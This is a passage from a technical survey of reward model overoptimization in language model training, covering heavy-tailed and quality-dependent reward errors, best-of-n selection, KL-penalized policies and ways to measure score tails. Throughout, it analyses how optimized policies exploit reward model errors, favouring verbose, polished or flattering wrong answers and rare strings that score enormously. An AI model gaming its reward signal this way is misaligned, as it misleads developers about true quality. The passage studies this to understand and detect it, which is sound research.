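With an unbounded heavy tail, E[e^(X/β)] is infinite for every β, so the tilted policy has no normalizing constant. The penalized objective also has no maximum, because by Theorem 3 a policy's average score can be arbitrarily large while the penalty stays near zero.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give an example that resembles an actual selection procedure. The example procedure draws n values from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution, with P(X ≥ x) = exp(−x^θ) and θ below 1. It picks the largest value with probability c/log n and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the mutual information between the choice and the values, which is a KL divergence, stays bounded, but the average chosen value grows without bound. With θ = 1/2 and c = 1, the information stays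 below 1 nat, while the average is about 10 for n = 1,000 and 17 for n = 1,000,000, compared with 2 for a random pick.

An objective without a maximum doesn't determine where training ends up. Kwa and colleagues state that the low-KL policies are only one family of high scorers. If the average score can grow without limit, it can also outweigh a large KL penalty, and some of that divergence may go into better responses. They think it more likely that score and KL divergence both go to infinity, potentially along with true reward, than that the divergence goes to zero.

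### Whether training would find the bad policies

A training run also has to find the extreme responses. In the Student-t example with t = 1,000, the base policy produces one about every 900 million samples, so a run that learns only from its own samples might never see one. A commenter on *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* argued that if training finds such responses, their scores should be so large that developers can easily spot them as outliers. Kwa called this a fair criticism and changed the post to say that detection could be "difficult" rather than "impossible". Kwa was mainly worried about future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect.

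Finite score ranges also matter. If a response has base probability q and scores s points above a typical response, it dominates the tilted policy only when s/β exceeds about log(1/q). A long string of unlikely tokens may have a log(1/q) of 1,000 or more, so at β = 0.1 it would need a lead of at least 100 points. In practice, an odd high-scoring string therefore doesn't cause catastrophic Goodhart unless its score is large enough to outweigh its low probability.

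Kwa and colleagues still expect problems under two modifications of the objective that sound common. One is to cap the KL divergence or steer it towards a target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a target in some experiments, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. The method raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

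By Theorem 2, a cap on KL divergence limits how much a light-tailed true reward can improve. Kwa and colleagues also think true reward would likely end up near its average under the base policy. They consider a policy that can vary three things: the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how large the error is when it does. At a fixed KL divergence, making the exploits more extreme requires reducing either quality or frequency. Once the errors are huge, average proxy reward depends mostly on frequency times error size, so reducing quality lowers it less than reducing frequency does.

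This argument is informal, but the factorization supports it for independent errors. In the one-in-a-million example, accuracy at 6.2 nats was 53%. If the rare error is 1,000 instead of 100, the optimal policy's accuracy at the same divergence is only 50.3%. As the error grows, the true gain available at a fixed divergence goes to zero, though accuracy never drops below 50%.

The other modification is to maximize a bounded function of the average reward, such as σ(E[U]), minus a KL penalty. Here the bad outcome follows from the theorems. The first term can't exceed 1, and with heavy-tailed scores a policy can bring it arbitrarily close to 1 with almost no KL divergence. With a penalty weight of 1, any policy within 0.001 of the best possible value must therefore have a divergence of at most 0.001 nats. If true reward is standard normal, such a policy can raise average true reward by at most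 0.045 standard deviations. Applying σ to each response's score before averaging would bound the rewards themselves, and Theorem 1 would no longer apply.

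## Errors that depend on true quality

Error that depends on true quality can push average true reward below its starting level, even if the error is Gaussian and averages zero at every level of quality. Independent error can't do this, though it can waste most of the selection effort.

### Two groups with different spreads

Take the two-level example again, with half of the base policy's responses correct (V = 1) and half incorrect (V = 0). The error is now Gaussian with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 for correct responses and 2 for incorrect ones. The odds that a response with score s is correct are

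2·exp(s²/8 − (s − 1)²/2).

The probability that a response is correct is 0.69 at a score of 1, 0.45 at 3 and 0.015 at 5. A correct response needs an error of 4 to score 5, which is four standard deviations for correct responses. An incorrect response needs an error of 5, but this is only 2.5 standard deviations because errors on incorrect responses vary more.

Best-of-n therefore helps only when n is small. The winner is correct 59% of the time at n = 3, 47% at n = 10, 11% at n = 100 and less than 1% at n = 1,000. If the errors were independent of quality, the winner would be correct at least 50% of the time at every n.

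The tilted policy follows the same course. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger optimization. The average of exp(λU) is exp(λ + λ²/2) over correct responses and exp(2λ²) over incorrect ones, so under the tilted policy the odds of a correct response are

exp(λ − 1.5λ²).

True reward rises until λ = 1/3, returns to its starting level at λ = 2/3 and keeps falling after that.

| β | Average score of correct responses | Average score of incorrect responses | Share correct | KL divergence (nats) |
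|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 54% | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 38% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 2% | 8.5 |

Tilting moves the mean of a Gaussian group by λ times its variance, so the average score of the incorrect responses rises four times as fast as that of the correct ones. The two averages are equal at β = 3, where true reward peaks. Average proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.5 under the base policy to 7.9 at β = 0.5, so overoptimization occurs here even though neither group has a heavy tail.

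### The condition for a fall

The turning point in this example is a case of a general rule. Under the tilted policy, average true reward is E[V·e^(λU)]/E[e^(λU)], with both averages over the base policy. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

d/dλ E_λ[V] = E_λ[V·U] − E_λ[V]·E_λ[U] = Cov_λ(V, U),

where the subscript marks averages under the current tilted policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves this identity for any bounded quantity in place of V. With U in place of V, the right-hand side becomes the variance of U, which is why proxy reward never falls along this path.

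Since U = V + X, the covariance is Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, X). True reward therefore falls exactly when

Cov_λ(V, X) < −Var_λ(V).

Optimizing the reward model lowers true quality only if the covariance between error and quality is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of quality. This means that in a straight-line fit of error against quality, error rises by more than one unit for each unit of quality lost. A weaker negative covariance slows the improvement in quality but doesn't reverse it.

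Both sides of the condition refer to the current policy. In the two-group example, Cov_λ(V, X) is −3λ·Var_λ(V). Under the base policy λ is 0, so error and quality are uncorrelated, and checking only that policy's responses for a linear correlation would not reveal the problem. Optimization creates the negative correlation by favouring responses with large errors, which are mostly incorrect.

### Why linear correlation alone can't produce a peak

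Majka and El-Mhamdi work out what happens when V and X are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. This is the case in which a linear correlation describes the whole relationship between them. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance. Then

E[V | U = u] = u·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Their lemma gives the same slope for the average above a high threshold. Expected true reward is linear in the score, so it either always rises with the score or always falls. The slope's denominator is the variance of U, which is positive, so the sign of a + c determines which.

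The lemma assumes that quality has a larger variance than error, so the line must rise, because c can't be lower than −√(ab). If error has the larger variance, the line can slope down. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and selection lowers expected quality from the start.

Negative covariance can raise the expected quality of a high-scoring response while lowering average true reward at a fixed β. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, changing c from 0 to −0.25 raises the slope from 0.8 to 1, so a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 3 instead of 2.4. But scores of 3 become rarer, and at a fixed β the average true reward under the tilted policy, λ(a + c), falls by a quarter.

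That formula also gives a straight line, because tilting a joint Gaussian shifts its means but doesn't change its covariances. For true reward to rise and then fall, the covariance of V and U has to change sign as the tilt increases. The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured therefore can't come from jointly Gaussian quality and error. If dependence caused those curves, either the average error must be a nonlinear function of quality, or the error's spread or tail must vary with quality.

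### Scale beats shift

In the earlier example from Kwa and colleagues, unequal spread makes average true reward settle at 1. V is standard normal, and only responses with V between −1 and 1 have any error, so 1 is the upper edge of the noisy band. They use the example to show that Theorem 6 needs independence, and that light-tailed errors averaging zero at every quality level aren't enough.

The tilted policy's average true reward also tends to 1 as β goes to zero, whereas with independent error it would be 1/β. If the noisy band lay between −3 and −1 instead, the average under both methods would tend to −1, below the base policy's average of 0.

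Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded true reward. Suppose the error at quality v is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(v), where σ is continuous and largest at a single quality level. Then expected true reward given the score tends to that level as the score grows, and the average quality of the best-of-n winner tends to it as n grows. If that level is below the base average, best-of-n with large n is worse than picking at random.

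They call this "scale beats shift". The log density of a score s at quality v is

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² + terms that don't grow with s.

At large s the first term dominates, and it depends on quality only through σ. If σ is the same for every response, so is the first term, and the second term favours the highest quality. The same can happen when the best and worst responses tie for the largest σ. Gui and colleagues also simulated errors whose spread was proportional to |V|, with V symmetric around zero, so the best and worst responses were equally noisy. True reward never showed a clear decline.

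They extend this to correct and incorrect responses by comparing three properties in order. The group with the heavier tail dominates the extreme scores. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger scale dominates, and if the scales are also equal, the group with the higher quality does.

These results hold in the limit, and a small difference in spread may never matter in practice. If the standard deviations in the two-group example were 1 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 2, correct responses would stay more likely than incorrect ones up to a score of about 11. An incorrect response would need an error of ten standard deviations to reach that score.

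In their simulations, Gui and colleagues drew V from a uniform distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and made the error about 7.4 times as spread out at one end of the quality range as at the other. They scaled the error to give six correlations between proxy and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95, and ran best-of-n up to n = 512.

- **When good responses had the noisier scores,** true reward was highest at n = 512 in all six cases.
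- **When bad responses had the noisier scores,** true reward peaked and then declined in the four cases with correlations from 0.5 to 0.8. The peaks came at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32. At a correlation of 0.5, true reward fell by 1.94 from its peak. The maximum possible value of V is 1.73, so selection had become worse than a random pick.

At a correlation of 0.8, the proxy had a rank accuracy of 83%, but true reward still fell by 0.60 after its peak. In the two cases with higher correlations, true reward did not decline up to n = 512, although the theorem implies that it eventually must.

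### The best correct answer against the best incorrect one

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* analyzes the same problem by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect samples. If a fraction p of the base policy's responses are correct, n samples contain about np correct responses and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the correct responses exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones, so its success as n increases depends on how quickly each maximum grows.

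For Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the maximum of n samples is roughly μ + σ√(2·log n). The maximum therefore grows faster with n in the group with the larger σ, however low that group's mean is. Whether accuracy improves from n = 1 to n = 2 depends on whether a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. For Gaussian scores, this happens when the mean score of correct responses, μ_c, is greater than that of wrong responses, μ_w.

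As n increases, best-of-n accuracy can therefore change in four ways. It rises throughout if correct responses have both the higher mean score and the wider spread, and falls throughout if incorrect responses have both. If correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls towards zero. If incorrect responses have the higher mean but correct ones have the wider spread, accuracy falls at small n but eventually approaches 100%.

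The same reasoning applies to other continuous distributions, with tail heaviness replacing σ. So heavy-tailed scores needn't be a problem, because the heavy tail may come from the correct responses.

Setting the two approximate maxima equal and solving for n gives an estimate of the turning point in the rise-and-fall case:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. The ratio is squared inside an exponential, so when the difference in standard deviations is halved, the problem seems to take thousands of samples to appear instead of fewer than ten.

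The formula estimates the n at which the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one, but accuracy can start to fall at a much smaller n, so n* is not a safe number of samples. Suppose half the responses are correct and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. For a spread difference of 0.5, the best n by direct calculation is about 5, close to the formula's estimate. For a difference of 0.25, the formula gives about 3,000, but accuracy peaks at about 74% near n = 30 and drops to about 63% by n = 3,000. The approximation for the maxima is also poor at small n. In the original two-group example, the formula gives 1.6, while the best n is 3.

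### Where the dependence comes from

One likely source of these errors is a feature the reward model has learned to reward for its own sake, such as length, a confident style or flattery. Gans models this by writing the proxy as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature. If the feature is unrelated to quality among the base policy's responses, it is independent error. The feature does damage when the responses that have the most of it tend to be bad.

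Gans gives an example with three possible responses, in which quality has a weight of 0.6 and the spurious feature 0.4:

| Response | Base probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the base policy, average quality is 0.743, and proxy and quality are positively correlated because C is so rare. As β falls, probability first moves from B to A, and average quality rises to about 0.86 near β = 0.03. Probability then moves to C, and average quality eventually falls to 0.4. C's proxy score is only 0.02 points higher than A's, so the policy doesn't become worse than the base policy until β falls to about 0.008. With a larger gap, this would happen at a higher β.

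The covariance identity also applies to features of the responses, such as flattery. If flattering responses score higher on average than other responses under the base policy, at least the first stage of optimization makes flattery more common. Average quality may rise at the same time, because its covariance with the score is still positive. An early improvement in quality is therefore not evidence that optimization has left such features unchanged.

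Gaps in the training data are another plausible source of these errors. If the base policy rarely writes answers that are polished but wrong, few comparisons will include them. The training loss depends only on the compared responses, so it does little to constrain the scores of the rest. Some polished wrong answers would get scores that are far too low, and others would get scores that are far too high. The average error could be close to zero, as in the two-group example, while optimization selects the overrated answers.

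Limited resources can create a trade-off even when the reward model correctly values everything it measures. Kwa and colleagues cite a scenario of this kind from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. When a response has a length limit and no space to spare, for example, giving more space to features that raise the score leaves less for qualities the reward model doesn't measure. By the covariance condition, true reward starts to fall once giving up quality raises the proxy reward, which happens when each unit of lost quality adds more than one unit of error.

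### What high-scoring wrong answers look like

Gui and colleagues studied the features of wrong answers that reward models score highly. On MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems, six of the 13 reward models tested gave their top scores to programs that were correct less often than average. For each of the six, they compared the wrong programs ranked in the top four of 32 responses with the other wrong programs.

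The high-scoring wrong programs were more polished and typically about 13% longer, with three more lines. They were also slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it. The largest difference in their favour was explanatory text outside the code, which was 13 percentage points more common, but examples and assertions were 13 points less common. This fits the idea that reward models overrate presentation. However, Gui and colleagues didn't change any of these features to test whether this affected the scores, and all six reward models scored the same pool of programs.

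They also included a deliberately naive scorer that rewarded verbosity. On all five tasks, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions, its top-scoring responses were correct less often than average. Rewarding length alone can thus produce quality-dependent error across different subjects.

Length doesn't always explain these errors. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored answers to mathematics problems without seeing the questions, the 1% of answers it scored highest were correct about 3 percentage points less often than average. Those answers were about 3% shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

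The dependence can also change with the base policy. When the reward model Eurus-RM-7B scored Llama 3 8B's programs on MBPP+, the top-scoring eighth were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, but when it scored Claude 3 Haiku's, the top eighth were correct 13 points less often than average. So even if a reward model's errors are harmless on one model's responses, they may not be on another's.

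## What each explanation predicts, and cases that mix them

If a reward model's errors are independent of quality, favouring its high-scoring responses can't lower average true reward below the base policy's, however heavy-tailed the errors are. A fall below the base average therefore rules out purely independent error. Most other patterns in average true reward, including a rise followed by a fall, fit both explanations.

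### Why independent error never does worse than the base policy

The result covers any rule that multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by a factor w(U), where w never decreases as the score rises, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For the tilted policy, w(u) = exp(u/β). For best-of-n, w(u) = n·F(u)^(n − 1), where F(u) is the probability that a random response scores below u. Keeping only scores above a threshold also qualifies. The proof has four steps:

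1. After selection, average true reward is E[V·w(U)]/E[w(U)], with both averages over the base policy.
2. Let g(v) = E[w(v + X)], the average factor for responses of quality v. Because X has the same distribution at every quality level, a higher v shifts the whole range of scores up. So g never decreases.
3. Take two independent draws of quality, V and V′. The product (V − V′)·(g(V) − g(V′)) is never negative, because both brackets have the same sign or one is zero. Its average is 2·Cov(V, g(V)), so this covariance isn't negative either.
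4. Therefore E[V·w(U)] = E[V·g(V)] ≥ E[V]·E[g(V)] = E[V]·E[w(U)]. Dividing by E[w(U)] shows that average true reward after selection is at least E[V].

Step 3 is Chebyshev's association inequality, which Gui and colleagues use to prove that expected quality rises with the score when errors are log-concave. None of the steps involves the tail of the error.

The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* says it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimizing something close to the true goal gives worse results than not optimizing at all. Part of the difficulty is that adding independent noise to the goal can never produce such a model, as the proof shows.

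Only step 2 uses independence, and it would still hold under the weaker condition that, at every threshold, better responses are at least as likely to pass as worse ones. So if true reward falls below the base average, a better response must be less likely to pass than a worse one at some threshold. But many quality-dependent errors also meet the weaker condition, so true reward that stays above the base average doesn't show that the errors are independent.

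### What the test requires

As with the tilted policy, errors have to be independent of quality within each prompt, and pooling prompts can hide a dependence. Suppose that for half of all prompts, a response is equally likely to be correct with an error of 0 or incorrect with an error of 2. For another quarter, every response is correct with an error of 2, and for the last quarter, every response is incorrect with an error of 0. Across all prompts, correct and incorrect responses have the same distribution of errors. But in the first half of the prompts, incorrect responses score 2 and correct ones score 1, so best-of-n with large n almost always picks an incorrect one. Overall accuracy drops from 50% to about 25%.

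The test also needs a sound measure of true reward. If unit tests reject correct programs written in an unusual style, and the reward model scores that style highly, measured accuracy can fall below the base level while real accuracy doesn't. Random marking mistakes do less harm. If they are equally common at every reward model score and the checker is better than chance, they shrink the measured difference from the base level without changing its sign.

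A small dip below the base average is weak evidence against independent heavy-tailed error. With 500 prompts and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Under independent heavy-tailed error, true reward eventually ends up just above the base average, so nearly half of measurements there would fall below it by chance.

Finally, the rule has to choose among the base policy's responses by score alone. Best-of-n does this exactly, but reinforcement learning may not.

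### The predictions side by side

The table assumes that true reward is bounded. It is based on the limits that Gui and colleagues derive for best-of-n and the factorization of the tilted policy under independent error.

| | Independent, light-tailed | Independent, heavy-tailed | Quality-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of true reward under best-of-n | The maximum for Gaussian errors; a plateau above base for Laplace errors | The base average | Anywhere from the minimum to the maximum |
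| True reward under tilted policies as β falls | Never falls | Never falls where a tilted policy exists; none exists if the tail is unbounded | Can rise and then fall |
| Can true reward fall below base? | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of more samples | Never harmful if the error density is log-concave | Usually helpful at first, then harmful | Helpful, harmful or each in turn |

The condition in the last row matters because some light-tailed errors, such as a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, can cause a temporary decline.

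It can be hard to tell from a best-of-n curve whether errors are Gaussian or Laplace. In the two-level example with Laplace errors of scale 1, accuracy is within 0.03 percentage points of its 73.1% limit by n = 20. With Gaussian errors, accuracy keeps climbing towards 100%, but Gui and colleagues show that the gap shrinks more slowly than any power of n. If the Gaussian is wide, the later part of the climb can look like a plateau.

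### One ranking, two explanations

We can't tell which mechanism is responsible from seeing true quality rise and then fall under best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Applying an increasing function to the scores leaves its choices unchanged, but can change both the tail of the error and whether the error depends on quality.

The same ranking of responses can have independent heavy-tailed errors on one score scale and quality-dependent light-tailed errors on another. In the two-level example with Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom), replacing each positive score u with log(1 + u) and each negative score u with −log(1 − u) preserves the ranking, so best-of-n accuracy rises and falls exactly as before. But the probability of a new score above s shrinks like e^(−3s), so the tail is light. The error also now depends on quality, with a median of 0 for incorrect responses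 and log 2 − 1, or about −0.31, for correct ones.

Training with a KL penalty does depend on the scale, because the tilt exp(U/β) uses the scores themselves. No tilted policy exists on the original scale, but one exists on the logarithmic scale for every β above 1/3. Its accuracy is about 61% at β = 1 and 67% at β = 0.5, then falls back towards 50% as β approaches 1/3. So a decline along the sequence of tilted policies shows only that the error is quality-dependent on the scale that the developer optimized.

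A fall below the base average is more informative. It rules out independent error under any increasing transformation of the reward model's scores, because best-of-n would pick the same winners under all of them.

The Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit of the learned score, which limits the choice of scale. But a correctness check that returns 0 or 1 has no matching unit, so the size of the error X = U − V depends partly on how the researcher converts one scale to the other.

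### Heavy tails and dependence together

Errors can be both heavy-tailed and quality-dependent, and the combination can be worse than either alone. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which true reward is light-tailed and the heavy-tailed error depends on it. True reward falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

A simpler coupling shows how a lighter tail can make quality fall faster as the score rises. Let quality V be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the error be X = V^(−1/α), so that P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x above 1. The worst responses now have the largest errors. Responses that score above 10 have an average quality of about 0.05 with α = 1 and about 0.0005 with the lighter tail α = 3. However, such scores are also about 100 times rarer with α = 3. For the same large number of samples n, the lighter tail makes little difference, because the best-of-n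 winner has an average quality of about 1/n in both cases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that if true reward and error are both light-tailed, dependence doesn't change the nature of Goodhart's effect. That holds for their jointly Gaussian case, but the earlier two-group example, with Gaussian errors of unequal spread, is a counterexample to the general claim.

Dependence can also make the error heavy-tailed overall when it isn't heavy-tailed at any single quality level. In the 2023 forum post, Thomas asked readers, as an exercise, to find an error that averages zero at every quality level but makes the expected true reward of top-scoring plans fall without limit. In the published solution, quality V has density ½e^(−|v|). Plans with V ≥ 0 are scored exactly. A plan with negative quality v has an error of either v² − v or −(v² − v), with equal probability, so half the time its score is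 v².

A plan can then score above 100 either by having V above 100, with probability about 2 × 10^(−44), or by having V below −10 and a positive error, with probability about 1 in 90,000. Nearly all plans that score above 100 are therefore bad, and their average quality is −11. At any one quality level the error takes at most two values, but across all plans P(X > x) shrinks roughly like e^(−√x), which is a heavy tail. So a heavy tail in the errors across all plans is not evidence that the errors are independent of quality.

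In other mixtures, the heavy tail limits the damage. Swapping the labels in the Student-t example makes incorrect responses score 1 point higher on average than correct ones. By symmetry, best-of-n accuracy then falls from 50% to 27% at n = 11, but recovers to 34% at n = 100 and 46% at n = 10,000. Accuracy recovers because the extreme scores selected at large n carry almost no information about quality.

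Rare faults can have the same effect. Suppose one response in a million in the two-group example, chosen independently of quality, has a Student-t error instead. Accuracy hardly changes up to n = 1,000, where it is still close to zero. But at extremely large n, the winner nearly always has a Student-t error, and accuracy rises back to 50%. The deep fall shows that the errors depend on quality, but a curve that ended at n = 1,000 would not reveal the heavy tail.

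### Selection can create dependence

Error that is independent of quality under the base policy can become dependent on it after optimization. Suppose a response's score is its quality (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect) plus an error. Half of the responses are correct, and the error is equally likely to be 0 or 2 for both correct and incorrect responses. If a developer keeps only responses that score at least 1, every correct response passes, but an incorrect one passes only if its error is 2. Accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, and the average error is 1 among the remaining correct responses and 2 among the remaining incorrect ones.

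If the developer trains a new policy to imitate these responses and then keeps only scores of at least 2, accuracy drops back to 50%. That is lower than at the start of the second round, but no lower than under the original base policy. So with several rounds of optimization, the base level in the test has to come from a policy whose errors are independent of quality, which may be an earlier policy. The exact tilted policy avoids this problem because it keeps quality and error independent at every β.

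### When learning dynamics cause the trouble

Reinforcement learning can also stall with a perfect reward model. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. They analyze a simplified policy with one prompt, a finite set of responses and exact gradients. If responses share no features, each response y has its own adjustable log-weight, which changes at the rate

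π(y)·(U(y) − E_π[U]).

The factor π(y) favours responses that are already common. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The log-weight of the mediocre response initially grows about 89 times faster than that of the best. The policy then concentrates on the mediocre response and progress almost stops, because the gradient nearly vanishes when one response has almost all the probability.

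Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a low score removes the delay. If the best response starts with probability p, they show that training takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with accurate scores and at most proportional to p^(−1) with the error. The guaranteed speedup doubles only when p falls by a factor of about 8,000.

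They found a similar problem when training a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints per response. With half a point for each constraint, the model sometimes learned only the one that was easier at the start, while a reward given only for satisfying both led it to learn both. Partial credit never ranks a partly correct response above a fully correct one, so it wouldn't have caused this problem in best-of-n. But when the model initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

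The same dynamics can push true reward below the base level even when error is independent of quality. In the earlier example with errors of 0 and 2, the average score is 1.5. Suppose the incorrect responses that score 2 are all the same text, while every other response is one of a vast number of rare texts. Under the equation above, the log-weight of the common text grows while those of the rare texts barely change. Proxy reward rises towards 2 and accuracy falls from 50% towards zero, which can continue for a very long time before the correct responses that score 3 replace it. The exact tilted policy would never go below 50% accuracy on the same scores. A fall in true reward below the base level is therefore weaker evidence of quality-dependent error during reinforcement learning than under best-of-n.

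Rare errors should also matter less in this kind of training. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently improbable responses, training on either gives nearly the same policy over any fixed training time, even with exact gradients. Their proof assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover enormous errors.

It is uncertain how much these differences matter in practice. A commenter defending Thomas's post pointed out that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning and best-of-n gained and then lost true reward at the same relative rate. The commenter took this as a reason to assume by default that training does about as well as selection.

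### The argument over independence

Critics of the post mostly accepted the mathematics but doubted that independence was realistic. One reviewer in Thomas's comment thread argued that people choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary situations, and that the relationship can disappear or reverse elsewhere. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of lifeless replicas. An expert's rating of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Another commenter thought that catastrophic Goodhart was much more likely to come from dependence than from independent heavy tails.

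In the reviewer's argument, the score's relationship to quality can either disappear or reverse, and true reward falls only if it reverses. If the score U becomes unrelated to quality V, the error X = U − V has a covariance of −Var(V) with quality. That is exactly the boundary in the covariance condition, so further optimization wastes effort but doesn't lower true reward.

Critics also questioned whether U = V + X describes anything real. The difference between any two functions can be called an error, but there is no reason to expect it to be independent of either function. Thomas had already acknowledged that X might be an unnatural quantity to single out. Defenders replied that some properties of a plan raise both its rating and its quality, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise only its rating. They said that treating the two groups as additive and independent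 was reasonable for a toy model, though probably false in real life. When a critic asked which realistic situations would produce independence, the defenders offered intuitions but no worked example.

Thomas also gave reasons to expect errors to depend on quality in either direction. Ambitious plans probably vary more in quality and are harder to evaluate, so their errors vary more too. But some very good plans may be easier to evaluate, for example if they come with a formal proof that a computer can check.

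The defence was partly about the model's purpose. Earlier work had shown that optimizing one goal can damage another, and the post was meant to show that optimization can fail even without that conflict. According to one reply in Thomas's thread, failures outside the proxy's normal range were probably more important overall, but the post wasn't meant to model them.

The never-below-base result also led to a dispute about the word "catastrophic". A commenter objected that ending up back at the base model's level isn't very bad, and worried that an AI company might read the theorems as a promise that optimization does no harm. The reply was that if alignment training leaves a model no better aligned than before, the developer still has an unaligned model. The reassurance would also hold only if the errors were independent.

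A reward model's errors are unlikely to all be exactly independent of quality, since features such as length and polish can affect the score and also vary with quality. Independence is more plausible for isolated faults, such as a huge score for any response that contains a certain odd string of characters. A single reward model could have both kinds of error.

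## Measuring the tail of reward model scores

Looking for heavy-tailed scores is easier than looking for quality-dependent errors because it requires only a large sample of scores, not a measure of true reward. The three standard tools for this all describe the proxy reward U, not the error X, and extrapolate from the largest scores in the sample to even larger ones.

### Quantile plots

A quantile plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a reference distribution. With n scores, the i-th smallest goes on the vertical axis and the reference quantile at probability (i − ½)/n on the horizontal axis. If the scores follow the reference distribution, up to a shift and a change of scale, the points lie close to a straight line. The right end curves upward if the scores have a heavier upper tail than the reference distribution and flattens if they have a lighter one.

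A Q-Q plot against a normal distribution shows only whether the scores have a heavier tail than a Gaussian. Laplace scores do, but they are still light-tailed, so an exponential reference is better for identifying heavy tails. On a plot against an exponential, Gaussian scores bend downward, while heavy-tailed scores curve upward with increasing steepness.

The few highest scores provide most of the information about the tail, but they are also the noisiest. Among 30,000 draws, the largest is typically about 4 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution, 6 for a Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom and 18 for a Student-t with 3. The t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is therefore easy to tell from a normal distribution, but telling the one with 10 from a normal can depend on a handful of scores.

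### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator turns the largest scores into one number. Sort the scores so that U₁ is the largest, choose k, and average the logs of the top k scores relative to the next one down:

H_k = (1/k)·[log(U₁/U_(k+1)) + … + log(U_k/U_(k+1))].

If the tail is a power law, P(U > u) = c/u^α, then among scores above a threshold t, the chance that log(U/t) exceeds y is e^(−αy). This means log(U/t) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, which the Hill estimator H_k estimates. A Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has α = 5 and a Hill value of 0.20. Analysts usually plot H_k against k and look for a plateau, which a power law should produce.

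The estimator is always positive (except for ties) and falls towards zero very slowly when the tail is light. For standard normal scores, it averages about 0.21 over the top 5% of scores, 0.13 over the top 1% and 0.08 over the top 0.1%. A single value of 0.20 could therefore come from either a normal distribution or a power law. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, even though the training loss leaves that constant arbitrary. For example, adding 3 to the normal scores lowers the top-1% value from 0.13 to 0.06.

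### Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution

For most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(U − u > y, given U > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the tail's scale and ξ sets its shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ, and a negative ξ gives the scores a hard upper limit. With σ = 1, the chance of exceeding the threshold by at least 10 is about 1 in 22,000 at ξ = 0 and 1 in 243 at ξ = 0.2. Unlike the Hill estimate, the fitted ξ doesn't depend on the arbitrary constant. With k scores above the threshold, the standard error of the fitted ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k.

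An estimate of ξ = 0 does not rule out a heavy tail, because some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, also have ξ = 0. The last column below repeats the earlier limits for independent errors and a bounded true reward.

| Distribution | Right end of exponential quantile plot | Shape ξ | Limit of true reward under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Bends down | 0 | The maximum |
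| Laplace | Straight | 0 | A plateau above the base average |
| Log-normal | Curves up | 0 | The base average |
| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom | Curves up | 1/ν | The base average |

### The first measurements

Kwa and colleagues appear to have been the first to use such tools to test whether reward models are heavy-tailed enough for catastrophic Goodhart. They examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They gave the models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens to score, and also had Starling score 16,000 short responses from the chat model Llama 2 7B.

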